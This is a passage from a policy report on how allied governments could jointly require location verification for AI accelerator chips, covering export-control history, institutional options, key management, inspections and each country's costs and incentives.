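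National governments were responsible for enforcement, and the Toshiba case showed how badly it could fail. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines for shaping ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the machines as a much simpler model. US officials believed that the machines helped the Soviet navy build quieter submarines, although some analysts pointed out that Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the sale.

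An employee of the trading company that arranged the sale wrote to COCOM about it in December 1985. COCOM had no investigators, so the complaint went to the Japanese government, which questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. Japanese police acted only in 1987, after Washington pressed the matter with its own evidence. Japan then barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, and a court fined it ¥2 million and gave two employees suspended sentences. In 1988 the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and shut its parent company out of most US government contracts, both for three years. By then Japan had raised its maximum prison term for such offences from three years to five.

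The case revealed two problems relevant to accelerators. The government that licensed a sale was the only one entitled to investigate it, and it had an interest in finding nothing. COCOM also had no agreed penalty, so one member's legislature improvised one against another member's company. A location check would have helped with the first problem. A milling machine in Leningrad sent no signal that could be checked against its paperwork, but if a chip that is supposed to be in Seoul fails to respond from there, other governments at least have a reason to ask questions.

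### Matching controls in return for a licence exception

In September 2024 BIS tried a looser method. It began to require licences for certain quantum computers, chips that work at very low temperatures, and equipment and technology for the newest transistor designs, but created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, for destinations that had put equivalent controls on the same item. A table on the BIS website shows which countries qualify for which items. The first version listed Japan, the UK and Canada but not South Korea, so an American company needed a licence to send Korea some goods that it could ship to Japan without one.

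The exception shows that governments can agree on technical wording without a vote in Wassenaar. Before the American rule appeared, the UK, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Canada had all adopted controls on quantum computers with the same unusual starting threshold of 34 qubits and matching error rates. Officials had evidently worked out the text together in private.

The 2024 exception doesn't cover AI accelerators, but BIS could write another for designers whose home governments require location verification. This wouldn't require a treaty or an act of Congress, but the United States alone would decide who qualifies and could drop a country by editing a table. The 2024 exception also relies on comparing entries in control lists, which is much simpler than checking whether a Korean chip's firmware resists tampering as well as an American one's.

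### What Pax Silica commits its members to

Pax Silica has nearly the right membership for an agreement on chip designers. It is a State Department initiative to coordinate the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Seven governments signed its founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). It had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF. Another document, the 2026 AI Opportunity Statement, has 35 signatories, but it is about expanding access to AI and has little bearing on controls.

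| Jurisdiction | Founding declaration | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, Japan, UK, Israel | Signed December 2025 | Signed |
| India | Signed February 2026 | Signed |
| EU | Signed June 2026 | Not among the first ten; expected to follow |
| Canada | Observer | Not among the first ten |

The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Germany and the Netherlands have also signed individually, but France and Spain, the homes of VSORA and Openchip, have not. Canada, where Tenstorrent was founded, has not signed either.

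The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is about a page and a half long. It consists largely of statements of belief and encouragement, and governments promise very little in it. They will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology, and they intend to take complementary actions "as appropriate" against unfair trade practices. The closest it comes to export controls is one sentence on the value of working together to enforce "our respective policies" for keeping sensitive technologies safe, and the word "respective" leaves every member with the policies it already had. The declaration does not mention export licences or chip tracking, and it contains no deadline, voting rule or penalty.

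*Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, describes the Pax Silica declaration as "a non-binding declaration of intent" and argues that it neither creates nor removes any instrument between states. A government could ignore the declaration without breaking any law.

Pax Silica's purpose may be a bigger obstacle than its legal form. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) interprets Pax Silica as the front end of an American effort to spread US technology and contain China's. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (IANS, 2026) reports that US officials at the June 2026 summit presented their approach as pro-growth rather than restrictive. Officials whose job is to sell American AI chips may not want to add a requirement that some buyers dislike. Foreign chip designers also get little from the sales effort. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements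 Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* notes that signatories get help buying US AI products, but that non-US companies appear ineligible for the consortia in the related American export programme.

The San Francisco Declaration, which ten governments signed on 15 November 2026, is more relevant. Its definition of sensitive technologies includes software, components and know-how whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). But it imposes no treaty-like obligations or automatic trade bans. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state who runs the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

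Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists five planned working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The last group could take up chip diversion if a member asked it to, but no government has announced that it will ask.

Two Pax Silica projects track goods, but not chips in use. The Silicon Highway would use cryptographic records and AI risk assessments to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50 million of US money. Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm an award by 17 November. Pax Pass is a platform for moving high-value AI products between partner countries. Neither project can replace a location check, because a verified shipment of servers could still go to China six months later. According to its published record, Pax Silica has no chip-tracking programme,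 and its only link to export controls is the promise to cooperate on enforcement and prevent illicit transfers.

Washington can still put pressure on members of a non-binding group. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, describes a draft American letter of August 2026 warning signatories of the two documents that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Singapore and Kazakhstan belong to both Pax Silica and the Chinese framework, so they had not treated the two as incompatible. An ally deciding whether to accept a location-check scheme under Pax Silica would have to consider that the conditions of membership may change after it joins.

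### Comparing the forms

| Form | Which of the seven belong | Does it bind? | How it decides | Could it carry a technical requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar | All but Israel, the EU through its members | No | Consensus, including Russia | Only as a condition for exempting a chip |
| COCOM, until 1994 | UK, Canada, Japan and ten of today's EU states | Politically, with a veto on sales | Unanimity | It listed goods and did not prescribe their design |
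| Matching controls | Any that Washington recognises | Through each country's own law | BIS alone | Yes, if BIS makes it a criterion |
| Pax Silica | All but Canada | No | No voting rule in its founding text | A working group could draft one |
| New plurilateral agreement | Whichever the founders invite | As the founders choose | As the founders choose | Yes |

Governments could combine these forms. A Pax Silica working group could write the technical specification, members could adopt it in national law, and BIS could reward them with a licence exception. Canada would need an invitation, and the exception would need some protection against sudden withdrawal.

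A still lighter option is a code of conduct. In 2021 the United States and a few partners planned a "voluntary, nonbinding written code" on using export controls against technology that enables human rights abuses, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2021). Governments can sign such a code quickly because it commits them to little, but it would not assure a Korean designer that its British competitor faced the same duty.

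### Proposals for a new regime

Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export administration, and Emily Weinstein, then at CSET, proposed a successor to COCOM in *COCOM's Daughter?* (2022). They argued that the existing regimes, which were set up to stop the spread of weapons, serve broader strategic aims poorly, and that producer countries which share those aims should form a new group. Emily Benson and Catharine Mouradian of CSIS made a similar case in *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (2023).

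One legal benefit of a new regime is that membership would automatically create the international commitments the European Commission needs before it can list AI chips. In 2025, all 27 EU states had to make those commitments specifically for that purpose.

Critics usually object that today's allies, unlike COCOM's members, do not agree on their adversary. The Dutch government's fight against the MATCH Act suggests that they are right about goods with a large Chinese market. The objection is weaker for location checks, because a government can want to know where its companies' chips are without agreeing to stop all sales to China. Critics also worry that a second list would divert attention from Wassenaar, which still covers conventional arms. This seems a minor drawback if the new list covers only one class of chip.

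American policy is a more serious difficulty. The United States now allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, so a Korean minister could reasonably ask why Rebellions should track its chips to keep them out of a country where Nvidia may sell comparable ones under licence. Licensed sales have volume limits and known buyers, which smuggling lacks, but this difference, though important, is hard to explain to a parliament.

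### Proposals for verifying hardware

Most proposals for international verification of AI hardware are meant to do more than catch smugglers. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for CNAS, suggests a secure module on each accelerator that could enforce export rules and might later support international agreements. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would go beyond the joint security features already described. Under the agreement, a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

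*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere, describes six largely independent layers of verification that states might use to check each other's compliance. One consists of security features built into chips, two of separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three of methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. The Toshiba case gives some support to the last group, since a whistleblower reported the violation when no official had. Baker and colleagues also warn that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against attack, and that a verification system needs safeguards against abuse by whoever controls it.

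In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and monitors all but small clusters. The treaty would bind allied chip designers like everyone else, but its purpose is to limit AI development everywhere, and it depends on China's consent.

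An agreement among seven jurisdictions and the United States could be much more limited. It needs a way to check whether a chip is still where its owner reported it, which takes only the first of the six layers and some inspections. The more ambitious proposals would require trust that these governments have not yet had a chance to build.

### Which chips, and what each must do

Members could sign a political arrangement with technical annexes instead of a treaty, and make it binding on companies through their own statutes. Congress and several parliaments would have to amend those statutes in any case. The arrangement would have to set dates by which each member enacts the changes, with audit requirements first and requirements for chip features later.

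The definition of a covered chip should be the easiest term to agree on. The UK, the EU and South Korea share a threshold of 6,000 total processing performance (TPP). Members could start with that threshold, but it would leave out FuriosaAI's RNGD and Graphcore's Bow. A single lower threshold of 4,000 TPP would cover both without requiring anyone to measure die area. But a designer could avoid it by selling a larger number of smaller chips just below the threshold, which the American performance density test was written to prevent.

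It would therefore be better to copy both tiers of 3A090, as they stand on the date of signature, into an annex. Members would keep the exclusion for device chips. They would amend the annex together, so BIS could not change a Korean company's duties by revising its own list. A two-thirds vote should be enough to amend the annex. A member that voted against an amendment could keep the old definition for sales at home, but the others would not have to treat its newly covered chips as checked.

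The annex should also specify which member is responsible for a chip. The simplest rule is to assign responsibility to the country where the company that sells the chip under its own name is headquartered. Britain would then be responsible for Graphcore's chips, even though Graphcore has a Japanese owner. If a company has had headquarters in two countries, as Tenstorrent has, the two governments would have to choose which of them is responsible when the company registers.

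As for the function itself, governments should specify the result and leave the circuit to the designer. A covered chip would have to:

- hold a secret key that nobody can read out or copy;
- sign challenges from approved landmark servers, at least once every 30 days while in use;
- accept new firmware only if the designer has signed it, and refuse old versions with known flaws;
- allow the designer to replace the signature method if someone finds a weakness in it.

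Owners would have to report chips that they switch off, store or scrap, because it would otherwise be unclear why a chip had gone silent. Accelerators already on sale that lack a protected key could qualify through audits.

The agreement should also commit members not to use the function to read a customer's work or disable the chip. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act already disclaims any mandate for kill switches, but an allied parliament would probably insist on a firmer commitment.

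### Recognising other members' checks

Without mutual recognition, FuriosaAI might have to pass separate tests in Korea, the EU and the United States. One existing model is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which about 30 governments accept each other's certificates for secure IT products. Members include the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, India, the UK, Israel and many EU states, although not all of them issue certificates. Experts from other members periodically review each national scheme that issues certificates.

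Common Criteria members generally recognise one another's certificates only up to a fairly low level of assurance. Many governments want their own laboratories to evaluate products that must withstand a skilled attacker with time and equipment. The key in an accelerator needs this level of protection because a smuggler may have the chip for months and a state's help in opening it.

An agreement could require two laboratories in different member countries to test each chip family once. They would try to extract the key, load altered firmware and fake a reply. Every member would then accept the result for all chips in that family until the designer changed the relevant parts. The duplicate test would add a fixed cost to every new design, and members might share that cost.

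Recognition also has to work under American law. The June text of the Chip Security Act would leave recognition to the Commerce Department, and a future administration could reverse the department's decision more easily than it could repeal a statute.

### Sales between members and beyond

Sales between members should need no licence for location purposes, but chips must stay registered when they cross a border. Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 500 Rebel100s from Rebellions, a Korean chip designer. Korea would keep the chips on its register until Japan confirmed that the buyer had installed them and that they had responded to a Japanese landmark server. Responsibility would then pass to Japan. If the confirmation did not arrive within, say, 60 days, both authorities would know which shipment to look for.

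Chips sold to a non-member would stay on the register of the designer's home country. The buyer would accept checks as a condition of sale, and the seller would need its government's authorisation for high-risk destinations. The rule should apply to the sale itself, wherever the chips ship from, because a designer could otherwise avoid it by shipping from a foreign foundry.

This would require Taiwan's involvement, because TSMC makes most of these chips there. Taiwan is outside Wassenaar and has taken part in Pax Silica only as a guest, largely because most governments do not recognise it as a state. The World Trade Organization avoided this problem by admitting it as a separate customs territory. A chip agreement could likewise be open to "participating economies", or members could make parallel arrangements through their representative offices in Taipei. At a minimum, Taiwan would need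 to tell each designer's home authority how many covered chips left its foundries. Without that count, a government could confirm that every registered chip had responded but not know how many chips were never registered.

### Responding to a breach

Most failures will have innocent causes, such as a dead network card or a forgotten spare. The agreement should distinguish a missing chip, a company that broke the rules and a government that failed to act, because each calls for a different response.

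If chips went missing, the national authority would alert its counterparts and have 60 days to find them or explain what happened. If a company turned out to have diverted the chips or falsified records, its own government would impose at least the minimum penalty that all members had enacted. In the meantime, other members could refuse the company licences. They would agree not to punish its parent or other firms from its country unless those had taken part, which would rule out sanctions like those imposed on Toshiba for its subsidiary's exports.

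If a government did not investigate, the other members could vote to suspend recognition of its checks. Its designers would then face separate tests and licences in every other member country until the government corrected the failure. This penalty is proportionate and needs no international court, but it works only if designers sell enough to other members for the penalty to matter. That is not yet true of FuriosaAI, whose known customers are all Korean. Losing the BIS licence exception might be a stronger deterrent for South Korea.

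Suspending recognition of the American system would hurt the other members more than the United States, and no wording in the agreement can change that. The agreement could at least let the other members suspend their own duties if Washington withdrew the licence exception without first making the agreed findings.

### Signing keys

A location check depends on several keys, and some give their holders much more power than others. The key inside each chip is the least contentious. If the chip generates this secret key when it first starts, neither the foundry nor the designer ever has a copy to lose.

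The designer then vouches for the new chip by signing its public key with a certificate key. Anyone who obtained the certificate key could give an ordinary computer in Seoul the identity of an accelerator that was really in Shenzhen. The designer should hold this key, in hardware that requires several employees to act together, and should publish every certificate in a log that nobody can alter afterwards. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose false website certificates. Members could compare the log with the foundry's delivery figures, and more certificates than chips would show that something was wrong.

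The key that signs firmware is far more dangerous than one that signs location replies. Its holder can make every chip of a given model run new software, which might copy a customer's AI models or stop the chip from working. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that building backdoors or kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile states. A signed location reply is neither, but anyone who stole or commandeered a firmware key could use it to add something much like a backdoor or kill switch to any accelerator.

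No government, including the designer's own, should hold the firmware key. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones, and planned for two federal agencies to each hold half of every chip's key. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found in 1994 that users could defeat the scheme and still encrypt their calls. Foreign customers in particular had no reason to buy a telephone whose calls American agencies could decrypt, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years. A regulator can instead check firmware by having a laboratory examine the code and confirm that the released version matches it.

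### Landmark servers

Geography limits who can run the servers. The eastern tip of China's Shandong peninsula is about 380 kilometres from Seoul. At 150 kilometres per millisecond of reply time, a server in Seoul can be used to rule out that a chip is in mainland China only if the chip's reply takes no longer than about 2.5 milliseconds.

A data centre in Busan, 325 kilometres from Seoul, could not reply that fast. Signals in optical fibre travel at roughly 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip takes at least 3.25 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. A server in Fukuoka, Japan, could easily check the Busan site, because it is only about 215 kilometres from Busan and more than 800 from the Chinese mainland. The Fukuoka server would be almost useless for checking a site in Seoul, where the best possible reply time, about 5.4 milliseconds, is at the limit for ruling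 out China.

Korea therefore needs servers on its own soil. But a server's operator can falsify its timings, and a government that wanted to shield a national company could do so without leaving its own network. One remedy is to place a second server in the same building under another member's control, in a sealed case with its own clock and key. A chip would pass only if both servers received a prompt reply from it. There is a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has long kept sealed cameras in nuclear plants it does not run.

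Members could share the cost of this network. They should rotate the foreign operators so that Japan, for example, does not permanently have a listening post in every Korean data centre, or Korea in every Japanese one.

### Location data and inspections

A full register of accelerators shows how much computing power each company and ministry has, and where. Competitors would pay for that information, and a hostile intelligence service would want it even more. Each government should therefore keep its own register and send the others only alerts, each listing the chip's number, the buyer, the date of the last good reply and the result that failed. Military sites could stay off the network and undergo national audits instead.

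Other members still need a way to tell whether a government has quietly rewritten its records. The government could send them a weekly hash of its register, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single entry. The hash reveals nothing about the contents. If an investigation later required part of the register, the other members could confirm that it matched what existed at the time.

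National inspectors would do most of the inspections, because they have legal powers and speak the language. An agreement could give other members the right to demand an inspection, but they probably would not use it, because accusing an ally damages relations even when the accusation is justified. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed such challenge inspections since 1997, and no state has ever requested one.

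Each year, members could choose some data centres in every member country by lot, which would avoid accusations of bias, and inspect them with observers from two other members present. Inspectors need not count every chip. If 2% of the accelerators at a large site are missing, checking 150 serial numbers chosen at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, since 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95. The observers should choose the serial numbers on arrival so that the operator has no time to borrow chips from elsewhere.

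### Washington, national capitals or a joint body

| | US control | National control with shared alerts | Joint body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Commerce Department | Each government | International secretariat |
| Servers | US agency or US vendors | Each government, with some under another member's control | Secretariat |
| Inspections | BIS officers, with the host's consent | National inspectors with foreign observers | International inspectors |
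| Main risk to sovereignty | Washington sees allied data centres and can change the terms alone | Pressure to accept foreign servers and observers | A majority can overrule a member |
| Main security risk | One breach exposes every member's chips | A lax or protective government hides diversion | One breach again, plus staff with divided loyalties |

American control would be the quickest to set up. BIS already has officers at embassies abroad who visit foreign buyers, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows that the technology works at scale. But American control would also show the US government where its allies' computing power is. A Korean company, for example, would be sending details of its Korean customers to a government that promotes its American competitors, and the Korean government could not be sure that the US would not use the data in a trade dispute.

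A joint inspectorate would treat all members alike. It could share equipment and work with regional inspectors while drawing its own conclusions, as the IAEA does with Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. But such bodies take years to negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, after more than a decade of talks, and took effect in April 1997. A new inspectorate also seems excessive for designers that ship tens of thousands of chips a year. An inspectorate would make more sense if China joined, because neither Beijing nor Washington would accept the other's national checks.

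National control with shared alerts fits the present membership best. Its weakness, which COCOM also had in 1985, is that a government may believe what its own company tells it. Foundry counts, public certificate logs, a second server and observers chosen by lot would each give the other members evidence that doesn't come from that government. These measures would need a small joint office to keep the logs, draw the lots and approve laboratories. The office should hold no signing keys or location data, so that an intruder would gain very little by breaking into it.

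## Weighing what each government gains and loses by joining

Joining would cost a government little money directly. It would have a larger effect on the country's purchases of American chips, its exports of goods to China and its public investment in domestic chips. For most of the seven governments, these interests are far larger than what their accelerator designers earn.

### What a member could expect

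Secure access to American chips and design software is the strongest reason to join. All seven jurisdictions run most of their AI on American chips, and their chip designers use American software. In May 2025 BIS told the main vendors of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order about five weeks later during trade talks. BIS has not issued such an order against an ally, but a government whose designers have no alternative supplier has good reason to want Washington's trust.

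Easier licensing is a less certain benefit. When the United States launched Pax Silica, the consultants Heidlage and Kolluru expected its members to get advanced chips and "respite from various export controls" (*US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*). Singapore signed the founding declaration, yet eleven months later BIS put it on the list of five countries that need licences for AI chips.

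Access to public buyers could be worth more to a small designer. From December 2027, US agencies cannot buy equipment containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers, so American purchasing law already restricts where chips come from. If the United States and its allies also required location verification, one certificate would let a designer sell to several governments. Among private buyers, a cloud company in Singapore that has to satisfy BIS would value a chip whose location it can prove, but a hospital would gain nothing from it.

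The governments also share some concern about AI itself. All seven signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. But China signed it too, and when one country catches a diverted chip, every country benefits, including those that didn't pay for the check. Shared concern therefore gives governments good reason to want a regime but little reason to join first.

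### Costs, customers and control

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American non-profit, argues that tracking features need extra components, power and processing. The effect on performance should be negligible for a chip that signs one challenge a month. The centre's more serious warning is that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism could locate chips in allied military and government systems.

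A designer outside the regime might gain customers who find American terms too strict. Nvidia has reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A cloud company that can't meet that condition is an obvious potential customer for a Korean or Canadian designer, although a sale in Malaysia or Singapore would still need a US licence.

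Governments also fund domestic chips partly to depend less on Washington. In August 2026 South Korea's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, pointed to a June US export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model and warned that such controls could return at any time. He said that Korea "needs to maintain its own capabilities" (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). Ha was talking about models, but the argument applies equally to chips. A Korean buyer who chose RNGD to avoid foreign control would not welcome a landmark server run by another government.

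### Beijing's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the Trump administration had allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip, a reduced-performance model made for the Chinese market. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reported that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who supposedly said Nvidia could track, locate and remotely disable its chips. Nvidia denied having any backdoor. The regulator's statement, quoted in English by TRT World (2025), also mentioned that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have "tracking and location capabilities". The Chip Security Act was then less than three months old and no committee had approved it, so Beijing was able to use a proposal that had not become law.

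Nvidia said in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology", but it accepted monitoring software that runs with the user's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence is one example, though consent means less now that Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use it.

Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying them, and H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 came to only about $50 million. The more powerful H200 had a similar reception after Washington approved it. In July 2026 Beijing was considering admitting 200,000 H200s, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). ByteDance and Tencent received H200s in August. Each had a US license for reportedly up to 100,000 chips but had to keep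 most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*).

These events are better evidence about the Chinese government than about buyers. Chinese companies asked for over twice as many H200s as Beijing was willing to let in, so fear of tracking did not deter them much. The H20 and H200 belong to the same Hopper generation, and a backdoor in one would presumably be in the other. Beijing had other motives for keeping the chips out. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) describes the limited imports as compatible with Beijing's campaign for self-reliance in chips. Quartz's *China questions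 Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* reports that the US commerce secretary had also said the H20 sales were meant to keep China "addicted" to American technology.

The customers who matter to allied designers are mostly in Korea, Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, and none of this shows how they would react. Nvidia's new requirement for neoclouds should provide the first real evidence. If many neoclouds switch suppliers in 2027, the objection about lost sales will deserve more weight.

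### Retaliation against allies

China has often punished US allies for cooperating with Washington, usually in trade unrelated to the dispute. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, Chinese authorities closed most of Lotte's supermarkets in China because the company had provided the land. Chinese package tours to South Korea stopped, and the number of Chinese visitors fell from about 8 million in 2016 to 4 million in 2017. In October 2025 China sanctioned five American subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean, accusing them of helping a US investigation into Chinese shipping. It suspended the sanctions a month later, during a truce with Washington.

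Canada had a similar experience after it matched the American 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. China replied in March 2025 with tariffs on Canadian canola oil, peas, pork and seafood. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit a quota of Chinese cars at a low tariff in return for relief for its farmers, and President Trump threatened Canada with a 100% tariff.

A location check does not stop anyone from selling to China, so it should provoke less anger than an export ban. But Beijing has already cited tracking as a security threat. It could also bar Chinese data centres from using chips with the feature, which would cost allied designers little because few of them sell there. Their countries would lose far more if China put pressure on memory, cars or farm goods.

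### What is at stake in each jurisdiction

| | Public money | American AI chips | Share of goods exports going to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | ₩826 billion to 2030 for domestic data-centre AI chips | 260,000 Nvidia processors promised | about 18% |
| Japan | ¥10 trillion to fiscal 2030 for AI and chips, much of it for manufacturing | Subsidised Nvidia clusters at Japanese cloud companies | about 18% |
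| UK | £100 million to buy British AI chips | Up to 120,000 Nvidia processors planned | about 5% |
| EU | €240 million for DARE, a project to design European processors | $40 billion of purchases intended | about 8% |
| Canada | C$2 billion for AI computing | Main supply for public and private computing | about 4% |
| Israel | ₪160 million grant for a national supercomputer | Nvidia processors in that machine | about 5% |
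| India | ₹104 billion for a national AI programme | Most of 38,000 shared processors | about 3% |

The export shares are for 2024 or 2025. The sums are programme totals from different years, and they aren't strictly comparable because some pay for chip design and others for computers that use American chips.

None of the seven governments is known to have said publicly whether chips from its own designers should report their location. Their published statements are about equipment controls or access to American chips. Their silence is weak evidence that they are indifferent, because ministries often raise such matters privately.

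**South Korea** has the most to gain and lose. Even if each promised Nvidia processor were only as powerful as an H100, together they would provide at least 25 times the computing power of the 40,000 cards FuriosaAI plans to ship in 2027. In 2025 the government tried to reserve half of a planned national computing centre for Korean chips by 2030. After two tenders drew no bids, it dropped the quota and other unpopular terms.

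Samsung and SK Hynix have far more at stake than the accelerator designers. Nam (2026) lists their memory plants in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian in *Jensen Huang's potential exit casts shadow over Korea's AI road map*. These plants need American permission for some equipment and Chinese goodwill to operate. Seoul also has leverage. James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington depends on Korean chipmakers. But American policy has conflicting aims. According to Jo (2026) in *Build in US or pay*, the Trump administration revived its threat in September to tax foreign chips unless their makers build in the United States.

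The November licence rule gives Seoul a more immediate incentive to join. It could push data-centre projects from Southeast Asia to Korea, although John Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI hub hopes rise as US chip curbs expose power*, notes that Korea is short of electricity and that Korean companies have invested in the affected countries. If Korea wants to become a regional hub, it has good reason to show that chips sent there stay in the country.

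**Japan** is nearly as exposed to China, which pressured it in January 2026 by banning exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about defending Taiwan. Much of the Japanese government's chip funding goes to manufacturing, especially to Rapidus, a new foundry that relies on IBM technology. When Japan adopted its equipment controls in 2023, the trade minister said they were not aimed at any particular country, and the government would probably present a location rule the same way. Preferred Networks, which uses many of its own chips, would lose few customers.

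**The United Kingdom** could test a requirement most easily. In November 2025 the government promised to be the first customer for British AI chips that met agreed performance standards. It could add signed location replies to those standards before Fractile and Olix finish their designs. Trade with China constrains the UK less than it constrains Korea or Japan. British officials have more reason to worry about American reliability, because in December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with the UK over unrelated trade complaints, three months after signing it.

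**The European Union** has come closest to a public commitment. In a joint statement with the United States in August 2025, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and adopt technology security requirements "in line with those of the United States". The statement isn't legally binding and doesn't mention location checks, but American negotiators will surely quote it. The planned purchases are over a hundred times the budget of DARE, in which Openchip and Axelera take part. The EU has also felt Chinese pressure. When the Dutch government took control of the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers ran short of parts.

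**Canada** sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it would struggle to refuse to join if other allies agreed. Its export credit agency has invested in the chip designer Tenstorrent, which also gives Ottawa a small financial interest in the outcome. But its funding for AI computing mainly helps researchers and companies get access to processors and does little for chip designers. Canada would most likely accept whatever Washington and the larger allies agree on, if it is invited to join.

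**Israel** depends on American firms for chips and jobs. Nvidia alone employs about 5,000 people there. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped Israel's chip imports, so a guarantee of supply would be valuable to it. Israel has yielded to American pressure over China before. It passed its 2007 defence export law after a dispute with Washington over Israel's upgrading of Israeli-made drones it had sold to China.

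**India** is the hardest case. It has few accelerators to track and has long resisted inspection systems that other countries designed. It sells little to China but imports over $100 billion of goods a year from it, including magnets and electronic parts that Beijing can withhold. Yet under its nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, India accepted international safeguards on its civilian reactors in return for access to foreign fuel and equipment. In a joint statement in February 2026, the two countries promised more trade in AI processors and cooperation on export controls, which might be the start of a similar bargain.

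### A decision with illustrative numbers

Suppose a government with a small accelerator industry compares three plans over four years: joining immediately, joining at the start of year 3, and staying out. The figures are illustrative.

- The features cost a member's designers $10 million a year.
- A member also loses $5 million a year in profit for each of the six other jurisdictions still outside, because buyers who dislike tracking can turn to designers there.
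- An outsider loses $5 million a year for each jurisdiction that has joined, through separate tests and lost public orders.
- If the United States acts against outsiders, each loses another $100 million a year.

Let *p* be the probability that the United States acts, starting in year 2, and let *n* be the number of other jurisdictions that join at that time. A member then pays 10 + 5 × (6 − *n*), or 40 − 5*n*, each year. The expected costs in millions of dollars are:

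- joining first: 40 + 3 × (40 − 5*n*) = 160 − 15*n*;
- joining late: (100*p* + 5*n*) + 2 × (40 − 5*n*) = 80 − 5*n* + 100*p*;
- staying out: 3 × (100*p* + 5*n*) = 15*n* + 300*p*.

| Chance that the US acts | No others join | Two others join | Four others join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stay out (30) | Stay out (60) | Join late (70) |
| 50% | Join late (130) | Join late (120) | Join first (100) |
| 90% | Join first (160) | Join first (130) | Join first (100) |

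Each cell gives the plan with the lowest expected cost, and that cost. Joining late costs less than staying out when *p* is above 0.4 − 0.1*n*, and joining first costs less than joining late when *p* is above 0.8 − 0.1*n*. A government that expects no others to join should therefore wait unless it is more than 80% sure that Washington will act. If it expects four others to join, that threshold falls to 40%.

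Governments can end up paying more if they all wait. If the chance of US action is 50%, a government that expects no others to join pays $130 million under its best plan. If all seven joined in year 1, no allied designer would offer untracked chips, and each country would pay only for the features, which cost $40 million over the four years.

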